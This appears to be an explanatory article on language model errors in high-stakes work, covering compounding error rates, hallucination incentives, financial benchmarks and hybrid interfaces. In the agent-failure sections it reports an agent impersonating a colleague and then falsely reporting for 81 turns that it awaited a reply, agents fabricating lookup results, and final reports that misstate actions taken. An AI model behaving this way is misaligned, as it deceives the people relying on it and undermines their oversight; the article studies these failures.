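# Language model errors in high-stakes decisions, and interfaces that combine models, people and fixed rules

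## How a language model takes part in a high-stakes decision

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer system that developers train on large amounts of text to produce text. Firms and public bodies have built these models into software that helps to make decisions or makes them itself. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025; LLM stands for large language model) lists healthcare, finance, education and cybersecurity among the fields that use such software. Some of these systems only advise, while others can send a payment or change a record on their own.

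A decision is high-stakes when its errors cause large losses, are hard to undo, or are discovered too late. A small error that sits in the accounts for a year may do more harm than an expensive one that someone spots and reverses within the hour. Jadad (2025), in *Making LLMs Reliable When It Matters Most*, distinguishes decisions by whether people can check the model's output before acting on it. A programmer can test a model's code before using it, but a firm that enters a new market on a model's advice often learns whether the advice was good only after it has spent the money and given up the alternatives.

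### Models, agents and tools

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running the model picks one, usually with some randomness. This randomness is the simplest reason the same request can get different answers.

Answers still vary when developers remove the element of chance by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this to a combination of rounding and changes in batch size. Computers store most numbers to limited precision, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, a computer gets 0 for (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ but 0.1 for 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰). A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch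 affects the order in which it adds numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but one can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the software chooses, and the texts diverge from there. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* reports that in one test by the lab's researchers, 1,000 identical requests to a large model produced 80 different outputs.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that removes this second kind of variation. Repeatable answers make faults easier to study, but the answers can still be wrong.

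A deterministic tool is ordinary software that always gives the same output for the same input, such as a calculator or a rule that refuses any payment above a set limit. It can still be wrong, for example if someone typed in the wrong limit, but it makes the same error each time, and a programmer only has to fix it once.

On its own, a model only writes text. Developers let it take actions by having it write requests in a fixed format, such as a function name followed by an amount and an account number. Other software carries out the request and returns the result as text for the model to read. This exchange is called a tool call. An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results, though the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* notes that published definitions vary.

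*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into the model and a "harness", the program that assembles what the model reads, runs its tool calls and schedules any checks. The distinction matters when something goes wrong. In 25 of 58 failed runs of one system, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the run, and the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

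### The steps of a decision

For example, a small firm might give a language model assistant access to its email, accounts and bank. The owner asks the assistant to pay a supplier's invoice for 18,400 euros. The work has six steps, and an error can occur at any of them.

1. Read the request. The supplier may have two invoices open, or may have sent a reminder for one that the firm has already paid. Vinay describes models settling on one reading of an unclear request without asking.
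2. Gather facts. The assistant has to find the invoice, the order behind it and the supplier's bank details. It may pick up an old account number, or fill a gap with an invented one.
3. Calculate. The lines and the tax should add up to 18,400 euros, less any credit the supplier owes.
4. Judge. Is the invoice genuine, is it due, and did the goods arrive in the state the firm ordered? No sum settles this.
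5. Act. The assistant calls the bank's software with an amount, an account and a date. It may get one of them wrong, or send the payment twice.
6. Report. The assistant tells the owner what it has done, and the message may not match what happened.

Errors usually carry over into later steps. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents share a task, and looked for the first fault that led to each failure. Where they could measure its position, it typically came 18 percent of the way through the run. In 42 percent of the runs the fault was a wrong decision made with adequate information, and in 26 percent it was a fabrication, such as a result for a lookup that never took place. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained information that contradicted the error before the run failed, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. These percentages are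 rough, because a language model annotated the runs and the tasks were questions and programming exercises in closed test environments. In the invoice example, an outdated account number picked up at the second step looks normal at the fifth, when the amount is right and the bank accepts the call.

Wang and colleagues also recount a run from a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was stored. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The damage came from how these steps connected, since none of them is a familiar model error on its own.

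A model's final answer deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked jobs in simulated business software. On the longest chains, excluding two environments in which no model passed, 77 percent of failed runs left the software in the correct state and went wrong only in the final answer. Two of the remaining environments account for nearly all of those cases, so the share may not carry over to other work. But an owner who reads that a payment failed, when it actually went through, may well pay again by hand.

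### How small error rates compound

Suppose each step of a task succeeds 99 percent of the time. Two steps both succeed with probability 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 percent. Six steps all succeed about 94 percent of the time, so in the invoice example roughly one payment in seventeen would contain an error. An agent that opens messages, searches records and retries failed calls can easily take fifty steps. The probability that all fifty succeed is 0.99 to the power 50, or about 0.6, so about four runs in ten would contain a mistake.

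If a model has accuracy *p* per step, its chance of completing *t* steps without error is *p* to the power *t*. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to calculate the task length at which the chance of success drops to some level *s*, which is ln *s* / ln *p*. The chance of success falls to one half after about 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy per step, and after about 693 steps at 99.9 percent. Small gains in accuracy therefore allow much longer tasks. To finish fifty steps without error 99 percent of the time, an agent needs about 99.98 percent accuracy per step, or one error in 5,000 steps.

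All this assumes that accuracy stays the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that nobody corrects them. Correcting errors helps. For the same accuracy per step, more invoices also go through without an error if the errors are concentrated on a few of them. Suppose one invoice in a hundred is a scan too poor to read, and the assistant gets every step wrong on that invoice and every step right on the others. Accuracy per step is still 99 percent, but 99 percent of invoices go through without an error, however many steps each one takes.

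Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9 percent of single jobs. If the jobs were independent, it would pass about 35 percent of chains of 20, but it passed 72.7 percent. They attribute part of the gap to lenient grading, because a chain could pass without passing every intermediate check, and part to correlation, because a model that succeeds at the early jobs in an environment tends to succeed at the later ones.

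Results can also fall below what the formula predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that Qwen3 30B succeeded on 22.2 percent of long tasks, when its record on short ones predicted 33.0 percent. It attributes the shortfall to agents persisting in an error once they have made it. That is probably only part of the explanation, because a task that needs every step right fails at the first unrepaired error, whatever happens afterward. The steps must also get harder, or errors must be repaired less often, when the task is long.

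There is direct evidence that steps get harder in longer tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two models the same opening steps in a short task and in one twice as long. Average accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer task in all four experiments, and the longer lists of data in the prompt seemed to be the largest single cause. Sinha and colleagues found another cause by planting mistakes in the record of a model's earlier answers while it kept a running sum. The more mistakes they planted, the worse its later answers became. Models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer were largely unaffected.

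Researchers disagree about how an agent's risk of failure changes as a task goes on. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* sets out an earlier proposal by the philosopher Toby Ord that each agent has a constant failure rate, like the decay rate of a radioactive isotope. Ord withdrew that proposal in February 2026 and argued in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the rate falls. Zhao objects that success rates across tasks of different lengths cannot show this. If agents fail early on hard tasks and keep going on easy ones, the combined failure rate will fall even when the rate within each task is constant or rising.

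Ord's other finding is a problem for high-stakes work. Two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of twenty for how long a task agents can complete with 99 percent reliability. So the 60 percent figure is best taken as a warning about scale, and a firm that wants to know how often its assistant pays invoices correctly will have to test it on whole invoices.

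A firm will have to test a model more than once on each task. Wan and colleagues ran every task five times. All 19 models scored between 85 and 92 percent when one successful attempt was enough, but between 42 and 86 percent when all five had to succeed. The stricter score matters for tasks such as sending a payment, because a firm cannot send it five times and keep the best attempt. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency separately from accuracy. It also measures how well an agent copes with disturbances, whether its stated confidence predicts its failures, and how severe those failures are. Severity is left out of the overall score, because an average would hide catastrophic failures in an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time. Across 15 models, the paper found that recent gains in capability had brought only small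 gains in reliability.

### Mistakes in unfamiliar places

People also make mistakes, and institutions have had centuries to adapt to them. Casinos rotate dealers because attention fades, surgical teams count their instruments, and bookkeepers enter every transaction twice. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that such safeguards work because human error is fairly predictable. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge and make more of them when tired. They also tend to have some sense of what they don't know; someone who is bad at calculus, for example, will often admit it. Schneier and Sanders argue that language models, by contrast, make mistakes seemingly at random, on easy questions as well as hard ones, and sound just as confident when they are wrong.

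If that is right, a safeguard can work as designed and still miss the error. A junior bookkeeper who has never dealt with the supplier will probably ask someone, and a manager knows to double-check a junior's work. The assistant, however, may handle a complicated tax question correctly and then copy the account number from the wrong supplier without expressing any doubt. Double-entry bookkeeping will not catch a misread invoice if the assistant writes both entries from it, because the books will still balance.

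Later tests support Schneier and Sanders's claim about confidence. Wan and colleagues analysed 219 failed runs on long chains. The agent asked for clarification or reported that it was stuck in only seven of them, and submitted an answer in the other 212. The claim about randomness looks too strong, because failures in the same tests were heavily concentrated in particular environments. Model errors do cluster, though it took many trial runs to find out where. Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that some of the models' odd behaviour resembles that of people. Models react to the wording of a question, as people do in opinion polls, and seem to lose track in the middle of long documents. Schneier and Sanders expect some safeguards against human error to work on models too, and suggest others that no person would tolerate, such as repeatedly asking the same question in slightly different words.

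### Three kinds of interface

The chance that someone catches the wrong account number depends a good deal on what the owner can see and who can stop the payment. These arrangements fall into three broad kinds.

| Interface | Who does the work | What the owner sees | What can stop a wrong payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | The owner types the amount and account into a form | The form, the balance and the list of payments | The owner, and any fixed checks in the bank's software |
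| Hybrid | The model prepares the payment or explains the invoice | The draft payment, with the invoice and stored supplier details | The owner, a deterministic tool, or both |
| Fully AI-mediated | The model interprets the request, pays and reports | The model's messages | The model's own checks |

Some hybrid interfaces put a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve, correct or decide before the payment goes out. Others use a hard gate, a rule in ordinary code that blocks any transfer to an account missing from the supplier list, whatever the model proposes. A person in the loop can still approve a bad draft, because people tend to accept a machine's output when they should question it, which researchers call automation bias. In a fully AI-mediated interface, the owner has less information, because the only account of what happened comes from the system that may have made the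 mistake.

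## False facts, wrong data and confident guesses

The assistant in the invoice example may make up the supplier's account number or copy one that belongs to a different supplier. Researchers call the made-up number a hallucination, meaning a plausible but false statement. The copied number can be harder to spot, because it has a real source and will pass any check that the account exists.

### Why a model guesses

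Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, traces such answers to both main stages of training.

In the first stage of training, developers train a model to imitate a very large body of text. Spelling follows patterns, so a model trained on enough text rarely misspells a word. But it can't work out a birthday it didn't learn in training, because nothing else about a person reveals the date. It can still complete a sentence about that person's birthday with a plausible date, because the training text contained many similar sentences.

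Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with an easier task, telling valid statements from false ones. They prove that a model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate when it sorts an even mixture of the two. A model that cannot tell a true birthday from a false one will therefore write false ones. They also estimate that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. A naturalist who has seen many species only once can expect to find many new ones, and similarly the number of facts that appear once indicates how many are missing from the training text.

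The proof covers models that have been through only the first stage of training. It assumes that their probabilities roughly match how often things occur in the training text, which this kind of training encourages. The proof does not imply that hallucination is inevitable, because a program that looks up answers in a fixed database and replies "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, though it would not be very useful.

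Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing persists through the second stage, when developers train the model to give useful and accurate answers, because of how most tests award points. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is better even if the chance of being right is one in a hundred. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests therefore also train them to guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

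A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. The expected score from guessing is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which simplifies to (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

A guess has a positive expected score only when *p*, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold *t*. A threshold of 50 percent corresponds to a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, 75 percent to three points and 90 percent to nine.

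Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and would guess right on 8 of the other 40. Without a penalty for wrong answers, it scores 68 if it guesses and 60 if it abstains. If each wrong answer loses three points, its 32 wrong guesses lose 96 points, and its score for guessing falls to −28. A firm can use the same arithmetic to decide when a model should pass a case to a person.

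Kalai and colleagues want testers to state the threshold in the instructions of the tests that developers already compete on. They doubt that extra tests for hallucination will help much while the main ones reward guessing.

This argument shows what the scoring rewards, but not how much of any model's guessing the scoring causes. One piece of evidence points to the second stage of training. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before that stage, meaning that its confidence matched how often it was right, but it was less well calibrated afterwards.

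### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a test designed to measure guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. In October 2026, the firm replaced questions that had become too easy and corrected faulty ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

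Hallucination rates differ widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 59 percent therefore does not mean that 59 percent of the model's answers were wrong. If a model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines the other 10, its hallucination rate is 50 percent, although only 10 percent of its responses were wrong.

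The share of all questions that a model gets wrong is often more useful to a decision-maker. The table below gives approximate shares, calculated from the accuracy figures, hallucination rates and net scores that Artificial Analysis publishes. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The last column shows what the score would be if each wrong answer subtracted nine points instead of one.

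| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score with a nine-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 | about −30 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 | about 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 | about −90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 | about 30 |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly and has the highest net score, but it also gives about six times as many wrong answers as Argon. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which suits someone willing to act on an answer that is as likely to be wrong as right. Most people would want to be more certain than that before paying an invoice. With a penalty of nine points, which suits someone who needs to be 90 percent sure, Argon has the highest score and Fable's is well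 below zero. The last column applies this penalty to answers given under the existing rules, and the models might guess less if they were told about it.

A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. A program that refused every question would have a rate of zero, and one of the lowest rates on the test, 8 percent, belongs to a very small model, LFM3-1.7B. Argon leaves about half the questions without a full answer. This may be a good tradeoff for a firm that has somebody to take over those questions, but it may not be for a member of the public with nobody else to ask.

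The gap between the models suggests that developers have a good deal of control over guessing. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88 percent on the original test in late 2025, and about a year later Argon had 4 percent on the revised one. The rate also varies with a model's settings. Carbon's is 11 percent at high effort, where it reasons more before answering, and 4 percent at medium effort. OpenAI's rate, however, rose from 50 percent for GPT-6 Astra to 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, even though three of the four people who wrote *Why Language Models Hallucinate* worked at OpenAI.

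Artificial Analysis has moved partway toward the scoring they proposed. Its overall ranking of models now gives 10 percent of the weight to accuracy on this test and 5 percent to avoiding hallucination.

### Wrong data from real sources

AA-Omniscience measures what a model can recall, but in most high-stakes work the model can look things up, which changes the errors it makes. *FinDeepIndicator* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 3,350 questions about financial indicators, such as profit margins, moving averages of share prices and inflation-adjusted interest rates. The questions cover the American and Chinese markets, 800 listed companies and ten years of data.

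To answer one question, about IBM's lowest ratio of liabilities to assets between 2019 and 2021, a model has to supply the formula, find total liabilities and total assets for each year, calculate the three ratios and pick the smallest. Yang and colleagues marked each step separately. They gave seven models a single web search per question, then let the best three work as agents that could search repeatedly and run calculations in Python. The three were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6-Max and Gemini 3 Flash, so the results do not cover the strongest models of late 2026.

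Most of the models gave the right formula more than 70 percent of the time, but even the best system got only about 40 percent of the final answers right. Accuracy fell most when the models had to collect the data. The gap between correct formulas and correct answers was wider on harder questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered about 52 percent of the easy questions correctly and fewer than 30 percent of the hard ones, though it gave the right formula about equally often on both.

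Yang and colleagues then took 100 failures from each of the three agents and identified the first error in each failure. In 87.7 percent of the 300 cases, the first error was a data error. The table breaks down all the failures and illustrates how each type of error could arise in the IBM question.

| First error | Share of failures | How it could look in the IBM question |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure extracted | 50.1% | The agent copies current liabilities instead of total liabilities |
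| Missing data | 19.8% | It finds the accounts for 2019 and 2021 but not for 2020 |
| Wrong period | 10.2% | It uses a figure from September instead of the end of the year |
| Wrong units | 7.6% | It treats liabilities in millions as if they were in billions |
| Wrong formula | 8.6% | It divides liabilities by shareholders' equity |
| Calculation error | 2.6% | It divides incorrectly or rounds too early |
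| Wrong thing reported | 1.0% | It gives the ratio for 2021 instead of the lowest of the three |

Many of these errors leave an answer that looks normal. If the agent never finds the accounts for 2020, it can still report the lower of the other two ratios, and nothing in the number shows that a year is missing. The answer may also be right by luck. A unit error in only one of the two figures is easier to notice because it makes the ratio a thousand times too large or too small. If both figures have the same error, the ratio is still correct, but an answer about the amount of debt would be wrong.

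The figure of 2.6 percent may understate how often agents miscalculate, because Yang and colleagues counted only the first error in each failure. If an agent used a wrong figure and then also divided incorrectly, they recorded only a data error. A second experiment tested calculation more directly by supplying the formula and the data. Accuracy on company accounts and economic statistics generally rose above 80 percent, and often came close to 100. Accuracy on indicators based on share prices remained much lower, especially on the harder questions. These often require many steps over a moving window of past prices, so there are more chances for error even with perfect data.

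The largest category is rather broad. Choosing the wrong entry in a table is a common error within it, but the breakdown doesn't count invented figures separately, so some of the 50.1 percent may be hallucinations. Others may be disagreements about which published figure is right, since companies sometimes restate old accounts. Even so, the results are a reason for caution at any firm that plans to make its assistant safer by giving it a calculator, because a calculator prevents mistakes in division but still produces a wrong ratio if the assistant enters the wrong liabilities.

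### Errors that reach voters and courts

Tests like these use questions written for the purpose, but another test used questions closer to those the public asks. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, 14 percent of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The share was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

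Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections.

Voting rules are difficult for a model because they vary by place and change between elections. A deadline from 2024 may have been correct when it entered the training text but wrong for a later election. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that a voter given an answer for the wrong year or state can miss a deadline or go to the wrong polling place. The voter may discover the error too late to correct it.

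An earlier study found more errors, though it covered a wider range of questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The two results are hard to compare because a question about a political dispute is easier to get wrong than a question about where to vote.

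The best-known problem in court filings is the invented citation. Legal citations have a regular form, with the names of two parties, a volume, a page and a year, and models reproduce that form easily. But the page on which a case appears is arbitrary, so a model without a real precedent to cite can produce a fake one that looks exactly like a real one.

Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, cites a public tracker that had found 1,598 US court cases involving such citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one, a court imposed sanctions of more than $110,000 on lawyers who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. The count is a poor measure of how often models invent cases, because it leaves out citations that lawyers caught before filing and those that nobody has noticed. It also probably grew partly because more lawyers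 used the models and more judges checked. But it does show that lawyers regularly miss invented citations, even though reading what they sign is part of their job.

### What searching and citing sources can repair

The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software searches the web or a firm's own files and adds the passages it finds to the text the model reads. This supplies facts that were rare in the training text or have changed since. The model can also cite the passages, so readers can check its answer. Kalai and colleagues note that several studies have found fewer hallucinations with retrieval.

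Retrieval depends first on the search finding the right material. The model usually writes the search terms, so it needs some knowledge of the subject. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about "MCP", which in AI software stands for Model Context Protocol. A model that takes the letters to mean "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing. If the search finds nothing useful, a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards a guess.

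A model can also find the right document and still report the wrong figure. The agents in the FinDeepIndicator test could run unlimited searches, but wrong figures were still the most common first error. A model can cite and link to IBM's real annual report but take the number from the wrong row. In one respect this is worse than an answer with no source, because a reader who sees a link to the official accounts has less reason to doubt the number.

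Some citations do not support the answer. States United describes an early 2026 study for *The New York Times*, which found that the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results frequently gave answers that their sources did not support. Checking that the cited page exists would not catch this error. Similarly, checking that a case exists would not reveal that a court filing cites it for something the judge never decided. Looking up every case in a legal database would catch the 15 invented ones, but somebody would still have to read the real ones to check that they support the filing.

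Retrieval also does little for errors that don't come from missing facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three each time. The word was in the question, so there was nothing to look up. Models process text in tokens, which can hide the letters. A related model that spells out the word before answering counts the letters reliably.

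When a question has an official answer, developers can display that answer instead of having the model write one. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced a plan to display information from the organisation Democracy Works when Americans ask ChatGPT about registration or polling places. If the software shows that information unchanged, the model can't misstate a date, but it could still request the page for the wrong state.

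No such official answer exists for most invoices and company accounts, so somebody has to compare the model's figure with its source. If the citation is just a link to a 200-page annual report, the reader has to find the right table, row, year and unit, and many will not bother. Software that shows the figure next to its source cell, with the column headings visible, reduces the check to a few seconds. In the invoice example, the owner would see the account number on the draft payment beside the one printed on the invoice.

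## Errors in long financial work

A wrong figure does more damage when other figures depend on it. In the FinDeepIndicator test, an agent copied the wrong liabilities figure and got one ratio wrong. An analyst valuing a company may use that ratio in a forecast, the forecast in a valuation and the valuation in a bid, without anyone rechecking the liabilities.

### Four chatbots and 35 Spanish stocks

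Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, tested chatbots on a task of this kind for Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV. At the start of each month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 companies in Spain's main share index, the IBEX 35, from 0 to 1, with higher scores for companies more likely to beat the index that month. The models could not have learned the results in training because they scored the companies before the results existed.

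They compared three methods. In the first, they asked for the scores with a simple prompt and let the chatbot choose how to calculate them. In the second, they used a structured prompt that prescribed a formula of twelve measures with fixed weights. In the third, a person reviewed the answers to the structured prompt and had the chatbot correct its mistakes over several rounds. They call the third method chain-of-thought reasoning, but that term usually means only that a model writes out its intermediate steps.

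Twelve measures for 35 companies make 420 values a month, most of them calculated from at least two other numbers. The chatbot then has to convert the values to a common scale, weight them and add them up. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk sort the errors they saw into four groups.

The first group of errors concerns finding data. One answer used the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a German staffing company, instead of those of Amadeus IT Group, the Spanish travel technology company in the index. Another combined 2025 earnings with a 2024 share price.

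In the second group, the data may be right but the chatbot misinterprets them. The price-earnings ratio is a company's share price divided by its yearly earnings per share, so a low ratio usually suggests that the share is cheap. In some answers, the chatbot treated a low ratio as a bad sign. The ratio carries 12 percent of the total weight, so a company that deserves 0.9 on it but gets 0.1 loses almost 0.1 from its overall score, which can easily move it several places in the ranking.

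The third group is calculation errors. One answer gave a weighted score of 0.71 when the correct result was 0.56. Some averages of two measures were higher or lower than both, which is impossible.

The fourth group of errors concerns how the chatbots handled their own work. One gave every bank the same default score, 0.85. Another acknowledged that it had a company's return on equity wrong and gave a corrected figure, but kept calculating with the old one. A chatbot's earlier totals are text, so unlike totals in a spreadsheet, they stay wrong unless the model recalculates them. A user who reads the correction may reasonably assume that the score has changed too.

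Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk don't report how often each error occurred, because they think the rates depend too much on the prompt and the model. They saw arithmetic and financial understanding improve over the ten months, but all four kinds of error still occurred in January 2026.

### What human review added

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk tested whether the scores were useful by simulating a portfolio for each chatbot and method. In each simulation, they bought the five stocks with the highest scores every month and sold short the five with the lowest, a bet that their prices would fall. They also measured directional accuracy, which is how often the scores correctly indicated whether a stock would do better or worse than the index.

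| Method | Average monthly return above the index | Directional accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 0.35% | 0.554 |
| Structured prompt | 2.24% | 0.579 |
| Structured prompt with human correction | 3.04% | 0.571 |

They conclude that language models need substantial human oversight to reach their full potential in this work. The returns only weakly support this. Monthly returns rose by 2.69 percentage points between the simple prompt and human correction, but 1.89 of those points, about 70 percent, came with the structured prompt, before any human correction.

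The other 0.80 points came from a step in which the chatbots got more rounds of prompting and a person pointed out their mistakes. A fourth group of chatbots, told to recheck their work but not told what was wrong, would have helped separate the effects of these two changes. The gain also varied by chatbot. ChatGPT's monthly return rose from 1.5 to 3.0 percent and Perplexity's from 2.3 to 3.5 percent, while DeepSeek's and Gemini's rose by only 0.2 or 0.3 points each.

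Directional accuracy fell from 0.579 to 0.571 with human review, a difference of about 11 of the 1,400 predictions that four chatbots made by scoring 35 stocks for ten months. This small drop does not show that review did harm, but it is hard to reconcile with a large improvement in the forecasts. Returns can rise without accuracy because the portfolio holds only ten stocks, and a few large price moves can decide its result. Accuracy varied less from month to month when a person was involved, which is a point in favour of review.

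Ten months is also a very short time to judge an investment strategy. The published statistics imply a standard error of roughly 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points for each chatbot's average return with human correction, which is more than the 0.80-point gain. The gain itself may be less uncertain because both methods covered the same months, but the paper tests only whether each return differs from zero. The corrections could also continue past the first trading day of the month. The reviewers used only earlier information, though someone who has seen prices move may find those moves hard to ignore.

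The study is stronger evidence that the errors exist than that having a human correct them increases profit. When Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk added better data, in the form of companies' official filings, the average return from the simple prompt rose from 0.4 to 1.0 percent, but the return with human correction fell from 3.0 to 2.0 percent. Much of the fall came from DeepSeek, which often failed to read long filings to the end. Without DeepSeek, the return with human correction was 2.9 percent.

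### Building a financial model from nothing

Stock returns are a noisy way to measure errors, since a stock chosen using a bad calculation can still rise. A spreadsheet with known answers gives a clearer test. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MBABench-2.0, a set of 101 such tasks. The agent gets data, instructions and questions, and has to build the whole workbook. The longest task would take a person with at least three years' experience an estimated 33 hours.

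An agent passes a task only if it answers every question correctly and breaks no more than a few of over a hundred rules about layout, checks and clarity. The best of the 20 agents, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra running in its Codex software, passed 16 percent of the tasks.

Not all of the other 84 percent had wrong numbers. When judged on the numbers alone, the best agent solved 59 percent of the tasks of medium difficulty or above, and 45 percent of the hardest. The rules about clarity matter because people can misread an unclear spreadsheet. Poeltl and colleagues recall that Barclays accidentally bought 179 additional assets from the failed bank Lehman Brothers in 2008 for this reason. A language model checked most of the rules and missed about 11 percent of the violations that human experts found, so the true pass rate may be lower than the reported one. Poeltl and colleagues did not test people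 on the tasks, so it is unknown how many would pass.

In one task, DayMonthYear, an agent must forecast a company's profit, balance sheet and cash flow on each of 3,653 days, then value the company and answer 130 questions. Some costs are stated as an average per calendar day but occur only from Monday to Friday. A cost that averages $100 a day comes to $700 a week, so the agent should enter $140 for each weekday. An agent that enters $100 instead records only $500 a week.

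The missing $200 a week adds up to about $104,000 over ten years, before tax and price rises. From the first week on, the company appears to have more cash than it does. As with the misread invoice, the accounts still balance, because the extra cash matches the extra profit.

An agent can also value the company at the wrong date. Excel's standard function gives the company's value on 31 December 2026, but the task requires its value on 20 July 2027, 201 days later. At a discount rate of 8 percent a year, an agent that doesn't adjust for this will value a $100 million company at about $96 million, which looks reasonable.

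Poeltl and colleagues stress that this task is difficult because agents must meet all its requirements across thousands of connected days, although no single requirement is hard. Only one agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Cowork application, answered all 130 questions correctly. It still failed the task because it had written the dates and the ten-year period into the workbook as fixed values, and the workbook broke when important inputs changed. Seven other agents misread a question about share capital and gave the balance, 933.6 million, instead of the movement in cash, 26.4 million.

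Models also do worse on harder work in investment research. *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) graded long written answers to 220 questions from investors. Claude Fable 5 met 49.2 percent of the criteria, and a system from Samaya, the company behind the test, met 56.0 percent. On the criteria that graders considered essential, Samaya's system scored 80 percent for easy questions and 37 percent for hard ones, which often involved several companies or a chain of findings. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* reports scores above 70 percent for analysing earnings but in the low 20s for financial modelling, which requires agents to combine many steps.

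### The errors that remain

Poeltl and colleagues identified the main cause of failure in every attempt that gave a wrong answer. Their results differ sharply between the 12 agents built on Claude and GPT models, which they call frontier agents, and the eight built on Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen.

| Main cause of the wrong answer | Frontier agents | Other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the instructions or poor professional judgement | 85% | 52% |
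| Errors in building or delivering the workbook | 13% | 47% |

One agent misread its instructions and paid staff their full monthly salary twice a month. One error of judgement was comparing a gross profit that included other operating income with a budget that left it out. Building errors include a loan with 45 quarterly payments instead of 46. Delivery errors include blank answer cells and formulas that display an error message.

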